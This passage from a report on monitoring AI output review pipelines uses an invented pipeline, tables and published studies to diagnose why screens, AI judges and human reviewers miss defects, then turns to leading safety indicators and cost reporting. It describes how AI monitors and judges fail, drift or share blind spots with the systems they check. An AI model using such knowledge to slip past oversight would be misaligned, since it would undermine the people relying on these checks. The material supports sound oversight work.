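The table shows how the measures move together under four causes in the invented pipeline. In the last row, the team raised the threshold to clear a backlog and then left it there. At that threshold, taken from the overload example, the screen detects 84% of defects and, at normal volume, flags about 400 items a week.

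| One week in the invented pipeline | Escalation fraction | Review time | Seeds caught by reviewers | Seeds caught by whole pipeline | Queue utilisation | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6.0% | 10 min | 90% | 81% | 80% | 38 |
| Reviewers rush | 6.0% | 7 min | 80% | 72% | 56% | 56 |
| Screen detection falls to 70% | 5.6% | 10 min | 90% | 63% | 75% | 74 |
| AI output gets worse, defect share doubles to 4% | 7.7% | 10 min | 90% | 81% | 103% | 76 |
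| Team raises the threshold | 4.0% | 10 min | 90% | 76% | 53% | 49 |

No single column identifies the cause. Utilisation is almost the same when reviewers rush as when the threshold is too high. Almost the same number of defects get through with a weaker screen as with a worse AI system, but the weaker screen lightens the queue and the worse system overloads it.

Together, the columns distinguish all four causes. Only rushing shortens reviews, and only worse AI output raises the escalation fraction. A weaker screen and a higher threshold are harder to tell apart, because both lower the escalation fraction and leave the reviewers' own detection rate unchanged. But the share of flags that reviewers uphold starts at 27%, then falls to 22% with the weaker screen or rises to 38% with the higher threshold. That rise can make the screen look as if it has improved.

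The pattern also changes over time. At 103% utilisation, reviewers may start to rush. If they cut reviews to 7 minutes, utilisation drops to 72%, their detection rate drops to 80%, and escaped defects rise to 112 a week. A manager who first looked at the figures then might blame the reviewers, although the problem started with the AI system, so it helps to know which measure moved first. The manager can use the table only to identify a possible cause, and still has to confirm it.

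### Whether the checks ran, and what changed

The quickest test is whether the logs are still arriving and cover the expected number of items, because a check that has been switched off can look like an improvement, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Crashes can also be mistaken for bad judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers blamed a different agent in 21 of these runs.

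Jarmak therefore recommends a third verdict, "indeterminate", for any item when there is no evidence that the check examined it. The right response is to run the check again and record both attempts. A team that repeats a check until the item passes, without counting the attempts, will accept some items by luck.

Next, the manager needs a dated list of changes to the AI system, the screen, the threshold, the review rules and the staff. Jarmak wants the screen's version and threshold stored with every reviewed sample, because without them nobody can later tell a model update from a change in the inputs.

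Even with such a list, overlapping changes are hard to separate. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes. The company had reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model on 16 April to keep its answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. The company's own tests did not reproduce it at first. Engineers isolated the third cause by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

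### Replaying old items through the screen

The team can test the screen by rerunning a fixed set of old items with settled verdicts. If the set contains 200 defective items, the screen in this invented example would normally flag 180. Since the items stay the same, a drop to 140 would mean that the screen has changed. If it flags 168, the team can rerun the set at the old threshold, and a return to 180 would show that the new threshold caused the drop.

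The team should compare individual decisions as well as totals. A new version might miss 15 defects that the old one caught and catch 15 others, leaving the total caught at 180. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI systems safely, proposes tracking the share of decisions that differ between versions. People can then inspect the items on which the versions differ, though a difference is not necessarily a fault.

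*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a similar method on AI judges that score another AI system's answers. The judge regularly rescored items from a fixed set of 200 with human ratings. When Li replaced the judge with a different model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and it never attributed the change to the system being judged. With only 50 fixed items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

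A small set can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In another test, Li made the judge harsher but left the system unchanged. With the smaller set, the change was wrongly attributed to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm on current items went off well before the fixed items had provided enough evidence. A team should therefore replay the whole set before it blames the AI system. It should also avoid running an ordinary 5% significance test after every new result, because doing so gave false alarms in 75% of Li's runs where nothing had changed.

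Replays are most useful before a new screen goes live. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three AI models as judges of research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, which about 200 test calls can tell apart:

- If all scores shift but the items keep their order, the team can recalibrate the threshold.
- If the order changes, no new threshold will restore the old decisions, and the team has to rescore the items.
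- If the scores bunch together, the team should not use the new version.

The third happened with a minor update to Mistral Small. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each.

A newer model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two successive updates of the same model moved its severity in opposite directions in essay-scoring tests. Changing an AI judge's instructions can also change its results. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite an audit of medical note-taking software in which a new instruction to the AI judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%.

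The replay should test the whole screen rather than each part separately. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) measured the combined verdicts of a panel of AI judges that Meta had been using for more than a year. The panel was no better than chance at recognising failures caused by the AI agent itself, although the figures for its individual parts looked acceptable. The people working alongside the panel had been making up for its weakness.

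### A blind second review

If the replay rules out the screen as the cause but reviewers are catching fewer planted defects, a second person should review a sample of recent approvals without seeing the first verdict. In the invented pipeline, about 4% of approved items are defective at the starting point, rising to 8% when reviewers rush. A second reviewer who catches 90% of defects would therefore find about seven defects in 100 approvals instead of four. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Sampling the approvals that were made fastest should make it clearer. The second review takes 17 hours, and a rushing team has 55 hours to spare.

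Hiding the first verdict matters because even experts follow wrong suggestions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms.

A disagreement does not prove the first reviewer was wrong. Luo and Gao describe a process in which a more experienced reviewer settles each disagreement, and the team then corrects the reviewer, the written rules or the AI judge. When accuracy falls below a limit, the team investigates people and software together. In one such investigation, the share of failures caught rose from 58% to 80%, but there was no comparison group to show what caused the improvement.

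### Comparing versions of the AI system

A manager who suspects that the AI system caused the change could measure its defect rate directly. Reliably distinguishing a 2% defect rate from a 4% rate would take about 300 hours of review, covering about 900 randomly chosen items from each version of the system.

Once a replay has ruled out the screen as the cause and planted defects have ruled out the reviewers, the weekly number of rejections can be used to identify the cause with almost no extra work. It would rise from 162 to more than 300, and only more defects in the incoming items could explain that.

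However, the inputs may have become harder without any change in the AI system. To find out, the team can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 current inputs and run the screen on both sets of output. If the new version is responsible, the screen should flag about 232 of its outputs and 180 of the old version's, a gap that chance would seldom produce. If both versions do badly, the inputs have changed. This comparison uses no reviewer time, but it misses any new kind of defect that the screen doesn't detect.

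### Auditing just below the threshold

The log will show whether someone raised the threshold. In the invented pipeline, the higher threshold removes about 200 items a week from the queue, and 12 of them are defective. This 6% defect rate compares with 0.3% for all unescalated items, so auditing the items just below the threshold finds defects much faster than auditing unescalated items at random. The 6% rate also means the threshold is too high, because the earlier calculation justified review whenever the chance of a defect was above 3.7%.

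U.S. Bank carried out this kind of audit and ignored the results. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network describes the case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank's software flagged transactions that might involve money laundering, but the bank capped the number of alerts to suit a staff of about 30 investigators. Staff regularly investigated samples from just below the alert limits. In November 2011 they reported that, on average, half the transactions in the previous year's samples had led to a suspicious activity report.

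In April 2012 the bank stopped the testing but kept the caps, because the caps let it employ fewer investigators. A later review of part of the period found that the bank had failed to report more than $318 million in suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. In a review pipeline, whoever is responsible for the backlog should not be able to raise the threshold alone.

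### The order of response

Once the action-level response has started, the team confirms that the checks ran, lists recent changes, replays the old items and, if necessary, starts the slower human reviews.

In the next table, the operations manager can slow the flow, but a release owner decides whether to stop it. The release owner is responsible for what reaches customers, and their performance does not depend on the size of the queue.

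| Confirmed cause | First response | Who slows or stops the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers rush | Review lead adds a second opinion on quick approvals of high-risk items | Operations manager, if careful reviews would fill more than 95% of available hours |
| Screen weakens | Screen engineer restores the previous version, or escalates every item of the affected type | Release owner holds the affected items until the replay is back to normal |
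| AI output gets worse | Engineers return to the previous AI version | Operations manager limits inflow at once; release owner stops releases if the error budget is nearly used up |
| Threshold is too high | Screen engineer lowers it, and reviewers work through the items just below the higher threshold | Operations manager limits inflow if the queue overflows again |

Switching off a faulty screen can make matters worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise checking that the fallback works before the system goes live. If the invented team turned off its weakened screen and released everything, all 200 defects would escape each week. If it sent everything to people, they would have 1,667 hours of work and only 125 hours to do it. The weakened screen still catches 70% of defects, so it should stay on until its replacement is ready.

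New scoring rules need testing too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which a drift alarm leads to new rules, but a person has to approve them before they go live, and the old rules remain available in case the new ones fail.

After the repair, the team should run the restored screen on everything released since the last normal replay. If the fault lasted four weeks, this would find about 160 defects that the weakened screen had missed.

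### Causes that cancel out

Two faults that occur together can leave a report looking normal. Suppose the invented screen's detection falls to 70% while the AI system's defect share rises from 2% to 2.6%. The screen then flags 182 defective and 419 sound items, almost the same as before. The escalation fraction, review time, utilisation and share of flags upheld stay the same, but escaped defects rise from 38 to 96 a week.

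Seeds planted before the screen would reveal its weakness, but not the worse AI output. The worse output shows up only after the screen is repaired, when the escalation fraction rises to 6.5% instead of staying at 6.0%. It is therefore best to repair one thing at a time and check whether every measure returns to its starting value. Li's method has a similar limit. If the judge and the system both change, it reports only the judge's change, because a changed judge isn't reliable evidence about the system.

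### Stale seeds

Seeds and replay sets lose value as the work changes. Reviewers may catch 90% of seeds based on last year's mistakes while missing more of this year's. If the catch rate for seeds stays at 90% but blind second reviews show reviewers catching fewer natural defects, the seeds are probably stale.

Fixed items can also raise a false suspicion when the company changes what counts as a defect, because a screen that follows the new rules will disagree with the old verdicts. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend pairing fixed cases with human review of fresh ones. When the old set no longer resembles current work, Jarmak would end that series of measurements and begin a new one, so that nobody mistakes the change of test for a change in performance.

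The auditors who check reviewers can also lose their independence. Late in the Meta project, reviewers' verdicts came to match the auditors' on every measure. Luo and Gao concluded that the audit could no longer measure the reviewers, not that the reviewers had become perfectly accurate.

### Shared blind spots

The hardest case is when an AI system makes a kind of mistake its screen can't detect. All four measures then stay normal, and so does the replay, unless the old items include that kind of mistake. Omissions are a likely example. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite tests in which eight designs for AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete medical note from the same note with a fact removed.

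Using a different company's model as the screen may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges shared errors about as much when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. Even a different type of model may not be enough, because in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

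To find such mistakes, the people doing the random audit should work from the source material, without seeing the screen's verdict. They should include some items where the screen and the reviewer agreed, since both may have missed the same thing. If the evidence still fits more than one cause, Jarmak recommends recording the case as unresolved and noting which missing observation would have settled it.

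## Whether these measures move before incidents

A manager can calculate the four measures, set limits on them and investigate every alarm without knowing whether the measures give warning of incidents. Spills at Texas City rose for two years before the explosion, but this one case does not settle the question, because spills may also have risen at refineries that had no explosion.

An early-warning measure has to change before incidents do, early enough for someone to act and more often than chance would explain. It also can't raise so many false alarms that people stop responding. "Before" needs a reference date, because a defect leaves the pipeline on one date, is discovered on another and may do harm on a third. When the invented pipeline's screen weakens, seeded and natural defects start getting through in the same week. The seeded-defect detection rate therefore can't fall before the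 extra defects escape, but it can fall well before a customer notices them. Queue utilisation might rise even earlier, since reviewers may cope with a heavy load for a while before they start to rush.

### Why it is hard to show

Incidents are rare, so a change in their rate can take years to detect. If one escaped defect in 1,000 caused a serious incident in the invented pipeline, 38 escaped defects a week would lead to about two incidents a year. If screen detection fell to 70%, there would be nearly four. At the error levels used earlier for seeds, the manager would need four or five years of incident records to tell these two rates apart. Ordinary safety data have the same problem. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) note in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention* that an injury rate can take hundreds of millions of working hours to become statistically stable.

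Reporting also varies. Oswald, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The use and abuse of safety indicators*, found that the indicators commonly used on Australian construction sites were open to manipulation and misinterpretation. In a review pipeline, a new complaints form could double the number of known escaped defects in a month even if the pipeline had not changed.

A warning can prevent the incident that would have confirmed it. If utilisation reaches 95% and the manager limits inflow, reviewers may never start to rush. The records then show an alarm with no incident after it, which looks like a false alarm, so the measures appear less predictive the better a team responds to them.

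### Construction sites and mines

Few studies have followed safety measures and injuries over time on the same site. Versteeg, Bigelow and colleagues (2019), in *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance*, searched the construction literature and found only two.

Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues published the more detailed study in 2017. According to Versteeg and colleagues, it tracked 11 measures on a five-year project in Australia, including safety talks, reported hazards and inspections, and adjusted them for hours worked. More toolbox talks (short safety briefings on site) led to fewer injuries for the first four months. Injuries then led to more talks for the next two. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that the measures did not predict the main injury rate in the expected way and that the findings give managers little guidance.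 Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, read the same study more favourably, as evidence that talks, observations and audits predict injuries and that injuries also predict them.

In a review pipeline, incidents can affect these measures as well as be affected by what they measure. After an incident, a manager may lower the screen's threshold and ask for more second opinions, which raises the escalation fraction, adjudication effort and queue utilisation. If another incident follows soon, all three measures will seem to have predicted it, although they rose because of the first.

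Alruqi (2019), in *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, combined the available construction studies statistically. Among measures that companies record regularly, inspections correlated with better injury rates at 0.51 and pre-task safety meetings at 0.45. These correlations are large, but both averages come from the same two studies. In one of those studies, the frequency of safety audits predicted injury rates on the same project three months later.

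For the other study, Alruqi used a sample size of 684 for the safety meetings, but Versteeg and colleagues report that the study collected 37 weeks of data from one project. If the correlation comes from weekly figures, the sample size is 37, and the study's true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.7.

Versteeg and colleagues also ran their own test on 47 projects by one Canadian contractor. More inspections and toolbox talks were associated with fewer injuries, but the effects were very small and were statistically significant only for injuries that needed first aid. They attribute this to the low number of injuries and recommend pooling data from many employers.

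Yorio and colleagues analyzed pooled data from 24,910 American mines between 2006 and 2017. Each additional near miss at a mine was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event there the following year, and each additional minor reportable injury with 4% higher odds. Permanently disabling injuries did not predict fatal events. They adjusted for hours worked but not for other lasting differences between mines, so these associations may arise partly because some mines are dangerous every year.

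Each extra near miss raises the odds of a fatal event by 3%, so ten raise them by about a third. That could help an inspectorate decide which mines to visit first. But the average mine's chance of a fatal event was below 2% a year, so a mine that treated ten extra near misses as an alarm would nearly always be wrong. In the year after a fatal event, mines reported 1.67 times as many near misses, perhaps because staff had become more willing to report them.

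In a study by Bayona and colleagues, trained observers scored the quality of safety briefings at 31 utility and construction organisations over three months in 2024. They also checked what share of high-energy hazards, such as suspended loads, had a safeguard that would work even if someone made a mistake. The researchers then counted injuries over the next four months. Each additional percentage point on the safeguard score was associated with 3% fewer serious and fatal injuries, but each additional point on the briefing score was associated with about 7% more. The researchers think the increase may reflect more open reporting.

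The study tested two scores against six kinds of injury, and neither significantly predicted the overall injury rate, so any single result deserves caution. But the score from directly checking safeguards did better than the score for a safety activity, as Hopkins would have expected. In a review pipeline, the closest counterpart to that direct check is the seeded-defect detection rate.

### Chemical plants and offshore platforms

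Major accidents are much rarer than injuries, and there is less evidence on predicting them. *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries*, a summary in the oil industry journal JPT, describes a review of 174 documents. The review found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and major accident risk, and of proven effects from using indicators. *Process safety indicators*, another literature review, concludes that nobody has yet found the "silver bullet". Inconsistent terms also make the results hard to combine. *Constructs of leading indicators*, a review of 93 publications, found that definitions and uses of leading indicators were mostly ambiguous.

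Some of the more encouraging results come from surveys of safety climate, the staff's shared view of how much priority their employer gives to safety. But many of these surveys cannot test prediction, because the most common design compares the scores with past injuries (Payne et al., 2023, *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*).

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) avoided this problem by also counting leaks on 28 offshore installations in the 12 months after a survey. Installations with worse scores had more leaks, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. The scores also correlated with leaks in the 12 months before the survey, so the influence may again run in both directions.

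*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) linked a survey at 42 sites of a chemical company to more than 14,000 incident records from the two years on either side of it. The scores predicted the more severe incidents for only three months, and the link would have disappeared in a yearly count. A test over a single long period can therefore miss a real warning, and a measure collected once a year may be out of date for most of that year.

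### The airport tests of 2015

Covert tests of American airport security show the difference between weak detection and frequent incidents. GBH's *Watchdog questions whether TSA can do its job* (2015) reports that investigators tried to smuggle simulated weapons and explosives past checkpoint screeners, and that the classified results leaked to the press. Officers reportedly failed 67 of 70 tests, according to The Washington Times (2015), a detection rate of 4%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 12%, which would still be very poor.

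The European screeners described earlier caught 88% of the weapons that software projected onto X-ray images. That test differed from the covert tests in its airports, its test items and the part of the process it tested. Image projection tests only the person reading the X-ray, whereas a covert tester also has to get past the scanners, the procedures and the other staff. After a further round of tests at eight airports, The Washington Times reported that investigators blamed technology and procedures as well as human error.

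The Transportation Security Administration runs the checkpoints, and a defence of it quoted in Techdirt's *TSA* is that the tests covered only one part of its security. That limits what the tests can show, but a weak checkpoint still leaves more for the other safeguards to catch.

The number of incidents depends on more than detection:

incidents = threats arriving × share missed × share of missed threats that cause harm

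In *Transportation Security* (Roth, 2015), the inspector general responsible for the tests told Congress that screeners checked about 1.8 million passengers and 3 million carry-on bags a day. Almost none of them carry a bomb. If nobody tries to bring one on board, there will be no bombing, however bad the screening is. No wave of attacks on American airliners followed the tests, but that does not show that screening worked. The test results showed roughly what would happen at the checkpoint if someone tried to bring a bomb through, but they did not forecast an attack.

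Planted defects provide the same kind of evidence. Unlike an airport, though, a review pipeline receives real defects every week (200 in the invented pipeline), so weak detection starts letting them through immediately.

Even there, the number of escaped defects can hide a drop in detection. Suppose the invented screen's detection falls to 70% while the AI system halves its mistakes. About 37 defects then escape each week instead of 38. To see the connection, a manager would have to compare the seeded rate with the share of defects that escaped rather than the number.

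Direct tests also have to be frequent to give early warning. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counts eight such audits since 2004, or about one every year and a half. At that rate, audits can expose weak screening, but not soon after it develops.

### What the AI evidence adds

None of the AI studies cited so far tests whether any of the four measures changes before incidents in a working review pipeline. The closest are He and colleagues' field study, which found no rise in reversed changes as the review load doubled, and the Eindhoven control charts, which showed a decline that staff also noticed. The laboratory experiments link people's behavior during a review to the defects they miss in that same review, but they don't show that a team's figures change before later harm.

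Published accounts of failures mention signals that existed beforehand, such as the missing flags on Anthropic's contractor platforms and U.S. Bank's own tests below its alert limits. Because these accounts were written in hindsight about known failures, they can't show how often the same signals appear in organisations where nothing goes wrong.

The sample in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also contains only failed agent runs, so it can't show how many false alarms a monitor looking for the original errors would raise. At the median, two-thirds of the run passed between the original error and its visible result, which would often leave time to act. However, even when something flagged a problem, no response removed the error.

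### How the four measures compare

| Measure | What it shows directly | What the manager has to infer | How early it can warn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded-defect detection rate | The share of planted defects that get through now | Natural defects are getting through too | One to four weeks after a fall of 10 to 20 points, often before complaints | Strong for present weakness, untested for later incidents |
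| Queue utilisation | Whether reviewers have enough hours | Reviewers will rush or leave items unread | Possibly before any extra defects escape | Moderate, mostly from hospitals |
| Adjudication effort | The time and opinions spent on each item | Reviewers are less careful, or cases are harder | Soon after reviewers change how they work | Weak and mixed |
| Escalation fraction | The share of items sent to people | The AI system, the screen or the inputs have changed | Within a week if a busy check stops, one to three months if the screen weakens | Weak as a predictor, good for finding checks that have stopped |

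The seeded rate comes first because it requires the fewest assumptions, although it still depends on realistic seeds. Utilisation comes second because the hospital studies link heavy workloads to worse outcomes, but hospital work is very different from reviewing AI output.

Review time ranks lower because good and bad decisions took about equally long in one experiment described earlier. The escalation fraction ranks last because it hardly changes when the screen starts missing defects.

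### A test on the pipeline's own data

An organisation can fill part of this gap from its own records. Serious incidents are too rare to use, but escaped defects and near misses are common enough to count. In a review pipeline, a near miss is a defect that passed review but did no harm because someone stopped it in time.

Chan and colleagues list what a company should record about defects in AI-generated work: what kind of review the item had, how much AI assisted with it, how severe the defect was, and whether it was found during review, before production or afterwards. They also recommend reporting how long defects took to discover. Auditing a random sample of released items, the same size every week, gives a defect count that does not depend on customers complaining.

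Before looking at the results, the team writes down the alarm limit, the outcome and the longest warning time it will count. Otherwise it can try different combinations until one seems to work.

The first test is a lagged comparison of each week's value of the measure with the share of defects that escaped one week later, two weeks later and so on, and with the share that escaped in earlier weeks. If the strongest link is with earlier weeks, the measure is probably reacting to escaped defects instead of predicting them. Cao and Goh (2019), in *Analyzing construction safety through time series methods*, used broadly similar methods to look for predictors of accidents in a Singapore construction company's records.

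The team should compare week-to-week changes rather than the raw figures, because any two figures that both grow over a year will be correlated. It should also account for the number of lags it tests. Testing six lags in each direction makes 12 tests, and at the usual 5% level at least one would look significant by chance almost half the time.

Next, the team checks how well the alarms would have worked. Suppose the invented pipeline has 104 weeks of records, with eight surges in which reports of escaped defects reached twice their usual level. An alarm counts as correct if a surge begins one to six weeks later. The hit rate is the share of surges preceded by a correct alarm.

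| Two years in the invented pipeline | Utilisation above 85% | Low seeded-defect detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 12 | 7 |
| Surges with an alarm beforehand (hit rate) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| False alarms | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Weeks of warning before each surge | 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Median warning time | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Probability that random alarms would catch as many surges | About 1 in 7 | Less than 1 in 200 |

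Utilisation has the same hit rate as the seeded rate and gives a longer warning, but its hit rate could easily be luck. The six-week periods before the eight surges cover 48 of the 104 weeks, so twelve alarms scattered at random, the number utilisation raised, would catch at least six surges about one time in seven. Seven random alarms, the number the seeded rate raised, would hardly ever catch that many.

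Real alarms tend to come in clusters, so this calculation overstates the evidence for them. A fairer check is to shift all the alarms forward together by different numbers of weeks and count how often the shifted alarms predict surges as well as the real ones. The team should also choose its limits using the first year's data and test them on the second. Even then, with only eight surges, a hit rate of six out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 97%, so the team should keep adding data before relying on it.

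Some of the six utilisation alarms counted as false may have been correct. If the manager limited inflow after two of them, nobody can know whether a surge would have followed, so the team should count those two separately. The team can also judge an alarm by what the investigation found. If replaying old items confirms that the screen has weakened, the alarm was right, even if a quick repair prevented a surge.

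Hiding the alarms from the people who would act on them would give cleaner data, but it is hard to justify where defects do serious harm. An organisation with several review teams can instead introduce the measure in a few teams at a time, in random order, and compare their escaped defects with those of the teams still waiting. That would test whether using the measure prevents defects, the kind of evidence the review in JPT found lacking in high-risk industries.

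## Reporting early measures beside cost and coverage

An organisation can use its early measures before testing whether they predict incidents, because they already help managers interpret the monthly cost and coverage figures. Suppose reviewers in the invented pipeline gradually cut their time per item from 10 minutes to 7, and nothing else changes.

| One week in the invented pipeline | 10-minute reviews | 7-minute reviews |
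|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Review hours | 100 | 70 |
| Average wait in the queue | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Items rejected | 162 | 144 |
| Review time per defect caught | 37 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Seeds caught by reviewers | 90% | 80% |
| Escaped defects | 38 | 56 |

Escaped defects rise by almost half, but only the last two rows show this. A manager who saw only the first five rows would have good reason to be pleased. Review costs 30% less, the screen still checks every item, and the queue is shorter. Reviewers also spend less time per defect caught, because they find more defects in the first minutes of a review than in the last. The drop in rejected items might even suggest that the AI output has improved.

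The flattering figures can lead the team to cut reviewer hours, which is hard to undo. With 70 hours of work a week, the team could shrink from 125 available hours a week to 87.5 and still have 80% utilisation. If planted defects or complaints later showed what reviewers had missed, the smaller team could not go back to 10-minute reviews, which take 100 hours a week.

Lijo describes a similar gap in a published claim. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, it said leading models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. According to the accompanying paper, GPT-5 drafts in about 4.5 minutes what takes an expert 404 minutes, but an expert needs another 109 minutes to review the draft. When that review and the redoing of failed drafts are included, the work gets done only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Even this range assumes the reviewer misses nothing,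 so the number of escaped defects is unknown.

### Break-even defect cost

Lijo distinguishes a stopwatch, which records only how long the work took, from a ledger, which also counts the work that missed errors cause later. In the example, the review team saves 30 hours a week, while the people who repair defects have 90 more hours of work. If those people work in another department, the saving and the extra work will appear in different budgets.

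To compare the two without assuming a price for defects, Lijo calculates the price at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = time saved ÷ additional escaped defects

With shorter reviews, the invented team saves 1,800 minutes a week but lets through 18 more defects. The change saves time overall only if an escaped defect takes less than 100 minutes to deal with on average. The organisation would lose 60 hours a week if each defect took five hours, and gain 24 hours if each took 20 minutes.

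The same division works for a change that adds review time. Lengthening reviews from 10 minutes to 13 would add 1,800 minutes and prevent nine escaped defects, so it breaks even if preventing a defect is worth 200 minutes. Of these three review times, 10 minutes is therefore best if preventing a defect is worth between 100 and 200 minutes. Above 200, the 13-minute review is better, provided the team has the hours.

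Lijo borrowed the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings. The calculation requires an error rate, which many studies of AI and productivity do not report. The experiment with business consultants described earlier did report one. On the task that GPT-4 handled badly, AI assistance was worthwhile only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

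The result is only as certain as the estimate of escaped defects. If reviewers miss 14 of 69 seeds over four weeks, the 95% range for their true miss rate is 12.5% to 31%. Compared with the usual 10%, that is 4.5 to 38 more escaped defects a week, which puts the break-even time per escaped defect between 47 and 400 minutes. The actual time of 300 minutes lies inside this range, so four weeks of seeds cannot show whether shorter reviews save time overall. If reviewers missed 28 of 138 seeds over eight weeks, the range would narrow to 56 to 226 minutes. The actual time would then lie above the range, showing that shorter reviews lose more time than they save. The manager should still respond to the alarm after four weeks, because the calculation is for deciding how long future reviews should take.

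Repair time also leaves out rare, serious harm. If one escaped defect in 1,000 caused an incident that took 5,000 hours to deal with, it would add an average of five hours per escaped defect, doubling the total from five hours to ten. Some harms, such as an injury, can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and an organisation that faces them should set a limit on escaped defects instead of looking for a break-even point.

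### Early measures without cost and outcomes

Good early measures do not show that a safeguard is worth having. In one of Lijo's tests, an AI reviewer checked every figure in 20 financial briefs drafted by a cheaper model. Checking every figure had caught every planted error elsewhere in the experiment, but these drafts contained no errors, so the reviewer corrected nothing. The arrangement cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

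The invented pipeline could end up in a similar position. Its reviewers now spend 100 hours a week to catch 162 defects, so human review as a whole saves time if each defect would otherwise have taken up more than 37 minutes. If the AI system improved and defects became ten times rarer, reviewers would spend about 75 hours to catch 16 defects. The seeded-defect detection rate would still be 81%, and utilisation would be a comfortable 60%. But the break-even point would rise to 276 minutes per defect, just under the 300 minutes lost to each missed defect. If reviewers also caught only 80% of the rarer defects, the break-even point would be 310 minutes, and review would take more time than it saved.

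That would be a reason to reconsider what the screen escalates, but not to stop checking. Lijo would accept a claim that no review is needed only after enough clean audits in a row. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean audits, all on the same kind of work, according to the formula given earlier for tests without a failure.

The measures also take time. The invented team spends 12 hours a week preparing and reviewing seeds, and a random audit of 100 items takes nearly 17 more. If the same reviewers handled both, utilisation would rise from 80% to 96%, past the action level. Someone outside the team should therefore do the audit, which would also make it more independent, and the report should include those hours in the cost of review.

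Readers also need outcomes to judge the alarms. If a report shows that utilisation set off 12 alarms in two years but not what followed them, readers cannot tell whether to trust the next one.

### A one-page report

The next table is a monthly report for the invented pipeline after reviewers have sped up. Each early measure appears beside a late measure that it helps to explain. Figures in brackets are for a normal month.

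| Early measure | This month | Denominator | 95% range | Alarm limit | Late measure | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation fraction | 6.0% (6.0%) | 40,000 items | 5.8–6.2% | Outside 5.3–6.7% in any week | Coverage: 100% by the screen, 6% by people (same) | None |
| Mean review time | 7 minutes (10) | 2,400 reviews | 6.7–7.3 minutes | Below 7.8 minutes | Review cost: 280 hours (400) | Second person rechecks a sample of quick decisions |
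| Seeds missed by reviewers | 14 (7) | 69 seeds | 12.5–31% missed | 12 missed | Escaped defects: about 224 (152) | Second opinion on high-risk items |
| Queue utilisation | 56% (80%) | 500 reviewer hours | None, full count | 95% | Average wait: 3 minutes (13) | No staff cuts until the cause is known |

Low utilisation, together with shorter reviews and more missed planted defects, suggests that reviewers are rushing, although low utilisation alone would normally be good news. The figure for escaped defects is an estimate based on the planted defects, with a range of about 170 to 305, assuming that the screen still flags 90% of defects.

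By the end of a month, customers will have reported only some of the defects in the output released that month. The report should therefore count reported defects by month of release and mark recent months as incomplete. Otherwise the latest month will nearly always look best.

Below the table, the team should list any changes of definition, with dates. If the review timer used to stop after five idle minutes and now stops after two, the mean review time will fall even if reviewers work as before. Calculating the figure both ways for a month or two lets readers separate the effect of the new rule from a real change. The times should come from logs, since people judge their own speed badly. Lijo notes that participants in METR's study of software developers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

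Most of these figures are needed more often than once a month by the people who act on them:

- **Daily:** The operations manager gets utilisation and the age of the oldest item. The screen engineer gets the number of items each check examined and flagged.
- **Weekly:** The screen engineer gets the escalation fraction, and the review lead gets review times by item type. The review lead also gets the seeded rate for the latest four weeks, because one week has too few seeds.
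- **Monthly:** The release owner and whoever sets the review budget get the one-page report at the same time.
- **Quarterly:** The board or risk committee gets the trends, the break-even calculation and a list of alarms with what each investigation found.

An alarm at the action level goes to its owner at once. The operations manager, whose own performance depends on the queue, should not be able to edit the monthly report before the release owner sees it.

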